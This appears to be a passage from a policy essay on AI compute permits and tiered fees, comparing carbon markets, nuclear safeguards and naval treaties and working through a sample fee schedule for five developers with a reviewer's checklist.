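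From 2008, companies could save allowances, which kept the price from falling to zero but let a surplus build up. The financial crisis cut industrial production, and companies also bought cheap credits from abroad. By 2013 the surplus was about 2 billion allowances, more than a year's emissions, and the price had dropped below €5.

The EU then tightened the system in stages. It postponed the sale of 900 million allowances, and since 2019 a reserve has taken in part of the surplus each year. The yearly cut in the cap rose from 1.74% before 2021 to 4.3% from 2024. Governments also sold more allowances and gave fewer away. Bornstein and Bedi note that the EU bases its free allocations on the most efficient 10% in each product area, while California uses 90% of the average. In early 2023 the allowance price briefly passed €100.

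Christoph puts the fall in covered emissions at roughly 47% and concludes that a flawed permit market can still be worth having. Recession, cheaper gas and subsidies for wind and solar power caused part of that fall. The political scientists Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the market itself prevented more than a billion tonnes of emissions between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the EU's total, although the price was low for most of that time. So the market helped even before the repair, but it caused much less than the full 47% fall.

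A compute market would have less time to correct such a mistake. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2019 did roughly the same harm as one emitted in 2013, so the EU could wait six years to start its reserve. If algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold a year, a FLOP would achieve about 47,000 times as much after six years, or about 730 times as much if it rose threefold a year. Nobody can be confident that either rate will last that long, but two years would be enough to make a large surplus dangerous. A compute regulator should therefore collect audited figures for at least a year before issuing permits, and let unused permits expire.

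California's market also caps emissions, but since 2021 it has had a price ceiling, which started at $65 a tonne and rises by 5% a year plus inflation. At that price, the state will sell companies as many allowances as they need to comply. These sales can push emissions above the cap, but the state must spend the money on equal cuts elsewhere. Auction prices in 2025 were less than a third of that year's ceiling of about $95, so the state has never had to buy those cuts, and it is unclear how easily it could.

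This is a reasonable choice for carbon, because a few million extra tonnes do limited harm and a price spike could turn voters against the system. Like the penalty in Roberts and Spence's scheme, it would suit the paid tier of a compute permit but not the hard ceiling. California can offset an extra tonne by paying for a cut elsewhere, but paying one developer not to train a model would not undo the harm from another developer's dangerous model.

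### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. Around 100 countries with little or no nuclear material have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual reports and inspections. To qualify, a country must stay within limits that include 1 kilogram of plutonium or similar material and 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

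An enrichment plant, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, could turn the exempt ten tonnes into about 46 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. That contains about 41 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA assumes that 25 may be enough for a bomb. The exemption is tolerable because these countries have no such plant, and building one is slow and difficult. Better algorithms similarly make each FLOP more useful, but they can spread in a research paper, so a compute baseline has no comparable physical barrier protecting it.

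The original protocol also left the IAEA with almost no way to check whether a country still qualified. In 2005 its board called this a weakness and changed the standard text. Countries with the new version must declare what they hold and admit inspectors, and they lose the protocol once they decide to build a nuclear facility. But each country had to agree to the change, and Saudi Arabia kept the old version until 2024, while it was building its first research reactor. A compute law should require every free user to admit inspectors from the start, even if the regulator rarely sends them.

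Iran's 2015 agreement with six world powers set hard limits on several quantities. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched gas. For ten years, it could use only about 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that do the enriching. At 3.67% enrichment, 300 kilograms of the gas contains about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

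The negotiators based the limits on how much warning time they wanted. If Iran broke the agreement, it was supposed to need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months. A compute agreement could set each site's chip limit the same way, based on how long governments need to respond.

The limits worked while the agreement lasted. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the uranium limits. In return, it got relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran exceeded the stockpile limit in July 2019 and began enriching to 60% in April 2021. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level.

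Uranium enriched to 60% has had about 99% of the work it needs to reach weapons grade, which is why the agreement set its limit far lower. Trained models pose a similar problem, because a developer may need little extra compute to add a dangerous skill to a strong base model. This is another reason for the ceiling to cover a model's whole lineage and leave a wide margin.

Uranium is easier to control in other ways. The amount needed for a bomb doesn't shrink several-fold each year, and Iran no longer had the 11 tonnes that went to Russia. A developer that hands over a model may still have a perfect copy on a few drives. Governments also can't restore the earlier position by removing the model, as they partly could by removing the uranium.

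### Warships

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a naval treaty in Washington. It limited each country's total battleship tonnage and the size of each ship.

| Country | Total battleship tonnage | Largest new battleship |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 tons | 35,000 tons |
| Britain | 525,000 tons | 35,000 tons |
| Japan | 315,000 tons | 35,000 tons |
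| France | 175,000 tons | 35,000 tons |
| Italy | 175,000 tons | 35,000 tons |

The navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of battleships and built hardly any new ones for a decade. The treaty limited each cruiser, a smaller and faster ship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but countries could build as many cruisers as they liked.

All five navies then built cruisers at or near the maximum. Many British cruisers of the First World War had displaced only 4,000 to 5,000 tons. The treaty was only part of the reason, since Britain already had a few cruisers of almost 10,000 tons and the other navies wanted to match them. But once rivals built to the limit, a smaller cruiser was likely to lose a fight.

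A compute ceiling of 10^27 FLOP could become a target in the same way, with developers planning runs of 9 × 10^26 because they expect their competitors to. High costs would discourage some of them. Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models far smaller even without a ceiling, which suggests that developers don't automatically train the largest model they can. Developers would be more likely to treat the ceiling as a target if the government described everything below it as safe. It would also help to cap each developer's total compute, as the battleship rules did with totals.

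A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruisers with 8-inch guns to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Japan responded by building the Mogami class, large cruisers with fifteen 6-inch guns each, and replaced the guns with 8-inch ones after leaving the treaty system. A developer could similarly train a model just below the ceiling and design it for a quick upgrade once the rules lapsed.

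The Washington treaty did not count aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons, which made them a free tier. Japan designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons to take advantage of this. The 1930 treaty closed the gap before the ship was finished and counted it toward Japan's limit. A compute regulator should expect developers to design around its baseline too, and should have the power to change the aggregation rule without a new law.

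The official measure of a ship's size left out fuel and reserve water for the boilers, so designers could build somewhat larger ships without breaking the rules. Japan and Italy also built cruisers well above the 10,000-ton limit and declared them compliant. Other navies suspected this but could not weigh the ships. Compute inspectors would face the same problems if a treaty defined training narrowly or gave them no access to the logs.

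The battleship limits also pushed some effort towards carriers. The United States and Japan turned unfinished battlecruisers into large carriers, which the treaty allowed, and in the Second World War carriers mattered more than battleships. The change would probably have come anyway as aircraft improved. Still, it shows the risk of limiting pre-training on the assumption that it will always matter most. Developers already have good alternatives in reinforcement learning and in running models for longer when they are used.

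Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's limits expired two years later. Other countries had time to prepare, because a battleship took several years to build and was hard to hide. A developer with enough chips could finish a forbidden training run in 90 days. Two years' notice would be useless if a country could gather the chips beforehand, so a compute treaty has to limit preparation as well as the run.

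### Violations that a regulator can make good

Most of these regimes can tolerate some cheating because the harm adds up gradually. If 95% of households obey a water restriction, the city saves most of the water it hoped to. A compute ceiling may have to hold every time, since one training run could cause a catastrophe. If each of twelve developers independently has a 95% chance of obeying it, the chance that they all do is 54%.

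Regulators of fish and carbon can also make violators give back what they took. Nova Scotia used to deduct up to three tonnes from the next year's quota for each tonne of excess catch, until a court found this punitive. In the EU carbon market, a company that is short of allowances must pay a fine of at least €100 a tonne and still hand over the missing allowances the following year. This works reasonably well in these cases because fish reproduce and carbon dioxide emitted this year does much the same harm as carbon dioxide emitted next year.

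The same remedy would work in the paid tier of a compute permit. A developer that overran its permits by 10^25 FLOP could give up 2 × 10^25 FLOP the next year, plus an extra amount to account for better algorithms. Giving up compute later could not undo the training of a model above the ceiling.

| Regime | Free tier | Paid tier | Ceiling | Main failure | Lesson for compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
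| Water, South Africa | 6,000 litres a month, in some cities only for poor households | Rising price blocks | In Cape Town, a flow restrictor for poor households that use too much | Unreliable supply and poor targeting | Provide chips as well as an exemption, and use one simple rate |
| Fish, New Zealand | Recreational and customary catch, counted inside the total | Tradable entitlements, and rising charges for catch above them | A fishing ban for excess catch of 74 stocks | Repeated excess in a few stocks, and a reason to dump fish | Subtract free use from the cap, bill often and check for hidden use |
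| Carbon, EU and California | Small sites | Tradable allowances, many of them free at first | A total cap, which California relaxes at a set price | Years of surplus allowances in the EU | Audit before issuing permits, let them expire and keep price relief out of the hard ceiling |
| Nuclear material | Lighter checks for countries with small amounts | None | Iran's limits on enrichment, stockpile and centrifuges | Weak checks on exempt countries, and the collapse of the Iran agreement | Inspect the free tier and set limits that leave time to respond |
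| Warships, 1922 | Carriers under 10,000 tons, until 1930 | None | Total battleship tonnage, and a maximum size for each ship | A race to build cruisers at the maximum size | Limit each developer's total as well as each run |

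## One schedule worked through for five developers

The lessons from water, fish, carbon and warships are easier to test on a schedule with numbers. The schedule below is an illustration and does not come from any law or published proposal. However, its baseline and ceiling match the levels at which Miotti and Aguirre would start supervising runs and then forbid them, as listed in *How to Catch a GPU*.

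| New compute in a year | Charge |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^25 FLOP | Free |
| From 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | $1 million per 10^25 |
| From 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP | $5 million per 10^25 |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | Not allowed at any price |

To keep the sums simple, suppose that each of five developers trains one model from scratch during the year and uses no other compute. Each developer's annual total, which sets the charge, then equals the compute used to train that model, which the ceiling limits. A real law would have to treat the two separately, applying the ceiling to each model and continuing to charge the top rate when a developer's smaller runs added up to more than 10^27.

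### What each developer pays

| Developer | Training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Calculation | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 10^23 FLOP | about 32 | Below the baseline | $0 |
| Start-up | 4 × 10^25 | about 13,000 | 3 × $1 million | $3 million |
| Leading lab with an efficient model | 8 × 10^25 | about 26,000 | 7 × $1 million | $7 million |
| Lab with a very large run | 5 × 10^26 | about 160,000 | 9 × $1 million + 40 × $5 million | $209 million |
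| Lab that wants a still larger run | 2 × 10^27 | about 640,000 | None | Refused |

The fourth developer uses about six times as much compute as the third but pays a fee thirty times as large. At $2 an hour, its chips cost about $700 million to rent, and the fee adds 30% to that. The fee adds only 5% or 6% for the start-up and the efficient lab.

At the top rate, a permit for the fifth developer's run would cost $959 million, but the run is over the ceiling, so the regulator refuses the application however much the developer offers. The developer can instead halve the run to exactly 10^27 FLOP and pay $459 million. According to Transformer, only one data centre, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, was thought to be large enough in late 2025 for a run of that size on a single site, so the ceiling would have excluded almost no one then.

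The other sizes are realistic. Based on Epoch AI's compute estimates, Meta would have paid $2.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI $5.4 million for GPT-4.5 and xAI $189 million for Grok-3. Epoch inferred GPT-4.5's compute from test scores, and that method's average error of 2.2 times in either direction would put the bill anywhere from $1.9 million to $29 million. Rising rates magnify measurement errors, which is another reason to bill from chip-hours.

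### The efficient lab's advantage

The lab that pays $7 million may well have a better model than the lab that pays $209 million. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used under 10^26 FLOP, so each would have cost less than $9 million in fees. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. Kaplan says a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article.

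The fee should reward the efficient lab if it is meant to save chips or electricity, but doing so is a fault if it is meant to reflect danger. In that case, the regulator also needs risk weights or capability tests.

The gap would probably shrink once the regulator counted all the compute the labs used in a year. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks developing it likely took more in total, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If the efficient lab used another 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP on experiments, it would owe $209 million too. The regulator can't estimate that total from the size of the final run. Epoch AI found that the Chinese developer MiniMax put a larger share of its spending into final runs, as one might expect of a company that can learn from the leaders, but Z.ai,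 another Chinese developer, did not.

### When algorithms improve

Suppose the schedule stays fixed while algorithms improve. The table shows the fee for matching the model that originally cost $209 million.

| Years later | Efficiency rises 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 9-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $209 million | $209 million | $209 million |
| 1 | $42 million | $7.3 million | $4.6 million |
| 2 | $4.6 million | $0.4 million | $0 |
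| 3 | $0.9 million | $0 | $0 |

Ho and colleagues give a central estimate of sixfold improvement, and ninefold for the models with the best algorithms at each date. The full range for the central estimate runs from no improvement to fiftyfold, and at fiftyfold the fee would disappear after one year.

The ceiling weakens just as quickly. At the sixfold rate, the developer that wanted to use 2 × 10^27 FLOP could legally match the forbidden model a year later with 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP and pay $126 million. If it waited two years, it would pay $4.6 million.

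One rule change repairs this. Each year the regulator multiplies every developer's FLOP by an efficiency index before looking up the charge. If the index is six, matching the old model takes 8.3 × 10^25 actual FLOP, which count as 5 × 10^26, and the fee is $209 million again. But the same rule applies to everyone else:

| Same run, one year later | Fixed schedule | With an index of six |
|---|---|---|
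| University, 10^23 FLOP | $0 | $0 |
| Start-up, 4 × 10^25 | $3 million | $79 million |
| Efficient lab, 8 × 10^25 | $7 million | $199 million |
| Very large run, 5 × 10^26 | $209 million | Refused |

The start-up's fee is now higher than its chip rental, which is about $56 million. If the index keeps rising sixfold, by the third year even the university owes about $1.2 million on a run that costs roughly $140,000 in chips. Keeping a fee constant this way is very expensive. The index makes sense for the ceiling in any scheme, but for the charges only if the government wants to slow progress and accepts that small developers will suffer first.

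Errors in the index are expensive too. If the regulator sets it at six when the true rate is three, the lab that matches its old model pays $459 million instead of $209 million. A single index may also overcharge small developers, because many new methods help large runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by only 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP but fourfold in a run of 10^25. If the start-up's own efficiency had risen only threefold, it would owe $19 million under a fair index, not $79 million.

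The index also needs a measure of capability, and scores after post-training are a better basis for it than perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. An index built on it would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. Developers could also manipulate it easily. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's argument that a company can make its pretraining loss look worse without harming the finished product, for instance by changing how it adjusts the learning rate late in training. To get a poor score on tests of the finished model, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie.

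### When a company splits up

The efficient lab can split into four equal companies, each performing 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Each company gets its own free baseline and pays $1 million, so the total charge falls from $7 million to $4 million. Splitting into eight equal companies reduces the total to zero.

The lab with the very large run has much more to gain from splitting. Five companies with 10^26 FLOP each would pay $9 million apiece, or $45 million in all. That saves $164 million, which could fund a great deal of legal work to arrange the split. Under a flat rate of $1 million, the same split would save only $4 million, the value of four extra baselines. The other $160 million comes from avoiding the $5 million tier.

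The repair is to add up the use of all companies under common ownership. The charges return to $7 million and $209 million.

The new cost falls on companies that merge for ordinary reasons. If the large lab buys the start-up, the start-up's 4 × 10^25 FLOP move into the top tier and cost $20 million instead of $3 million. A government worried about concentration might welcome the extra $17 million because it discourages takeovers, but the charge could also prevent the rescue of a start-up that is running out of money. The regulator also has to trace who controls whom, and a developer's friends and former employees can still set up companies that the developer doesn't legally control.

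### When computation moves to inference

So far the five developers have paid only for training. *Beyond Training* found that none of the compute threshold regimes it examined imposes a duty on inference either. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a frontier model below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a model, and using more compute on each answer.

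Suppose the efficient lab planned to use 8 × 10^25 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^26 for answering customers. It instead halves the training run and lets the smaller model reason for longer, which raises its inference compute to 2.6 × 10^26. If the answers are as good as before, the lab has cut its charge from $7 million to $3 million while using slightly more compute in total.

A second rate repairs this: $1 million for every 10^25 FLOP of inference, with no free amount.

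| Plan | Training fee | Inference fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | $7 million | $20 million | $27 million |
| Less training, more inference | $3 million | $26 million | $29 million |

The lab no longer saves money by switching, but the repair makes its unchanged original plan almost four times as expensive. A start-up with 10^26 FLOP of inference would owe $13 million instead of $3 million, so the schedule now charges companies mainly for serving customers. If inference went through the same rising tiers as training, the lab's original plan would cost $99 million.

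Having two rates also brings back arguments over whether a given job is training or inference. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses a tax on purchases of data-centre compute. It would cover both uses, and the data-centre operator could pay it to the government. That would be easier to run, but an operator that bills by the chip-hour can't readily tell training from inference, so the tax would need a single rate. At $1 million per 10^25, the very large training run would owe $49 million instead of $209 million.

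Revenue from inference would also fall as models became cheaper to run. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxes on tokens, objects that a company producing the same thousand tokens with half the compute would pay half the FLOP tax, although the tokens replace just as much human work. It would accept a mixture of the two taxes. The objection matters less for a charge meant to restrain computing.

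The inference fee would do very little to prevent dangerous uses. In tests for the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed one simulated cyberattack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, only when testers allowed them at least 30 million tokens. Running a 200-billion-parameter model for that many tokens takes roughly 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or eight hours on one H100. The rental would cost about $17 and the fee would add $1.20, which is too little to deter anyone planning an attack.

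Together, the repairs also raise the fee sharply. If the efficient lab carries out its original plan a year later, with an index of six on training and a fee on inference, it owes $219 million, compared with $7 million under the original schedule. Its chips cost about $390 million to rent, so the fee has grown from a small surcharge to more than half the cost of renting the hardware.

### A checklist for reviewing a proposed scheme

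A reviewer can use these questions to check any draft. Answering several of them means recalculating the bills, which takes an afternoon with a spreadsheet and is worth doing before reading the preamble.

1. Which aim comes first when two of them conflict, and does the unit fit that aim?
2. Does the authority have legal power to charge, to refuse and to inspect, including at data centres abroad?
3. Does the text list what counts as training? A recital of the EU's AI Act names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, while the 2023 US executive order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025).
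4. Does the charge apply to new operations and the ceiling to a model's whole lineage?
5. What does a developer owe just below and just above each boundary?
6. What happens to the largest bill if the developer splits into five companies?
7. What do the same capabilities cost after one, two and three years if efficiency rises threefold, sixfold or ninefold a year? Repeat this for the smallest developer if the tiers follow an index.
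8. Does the bill fall if a developer halves its training and doubles its inference?
9. How many developers will pay in three years, and can the regulator check them all? Epoch AI projected tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, which now looks high.
10. If permits are limited, who gets them, when do they expire, and how many may one company hold?
11. Can a developer pay more to avoid a safety test?
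12. How many days would pass between a run crossing the ceiling and somebody cutting the power?
13. Who may lower the ceiling, who may raise it, and does either of them receive the revenue?
14. How large a model could the richest developer train in the first 90 days after the law lapsed?
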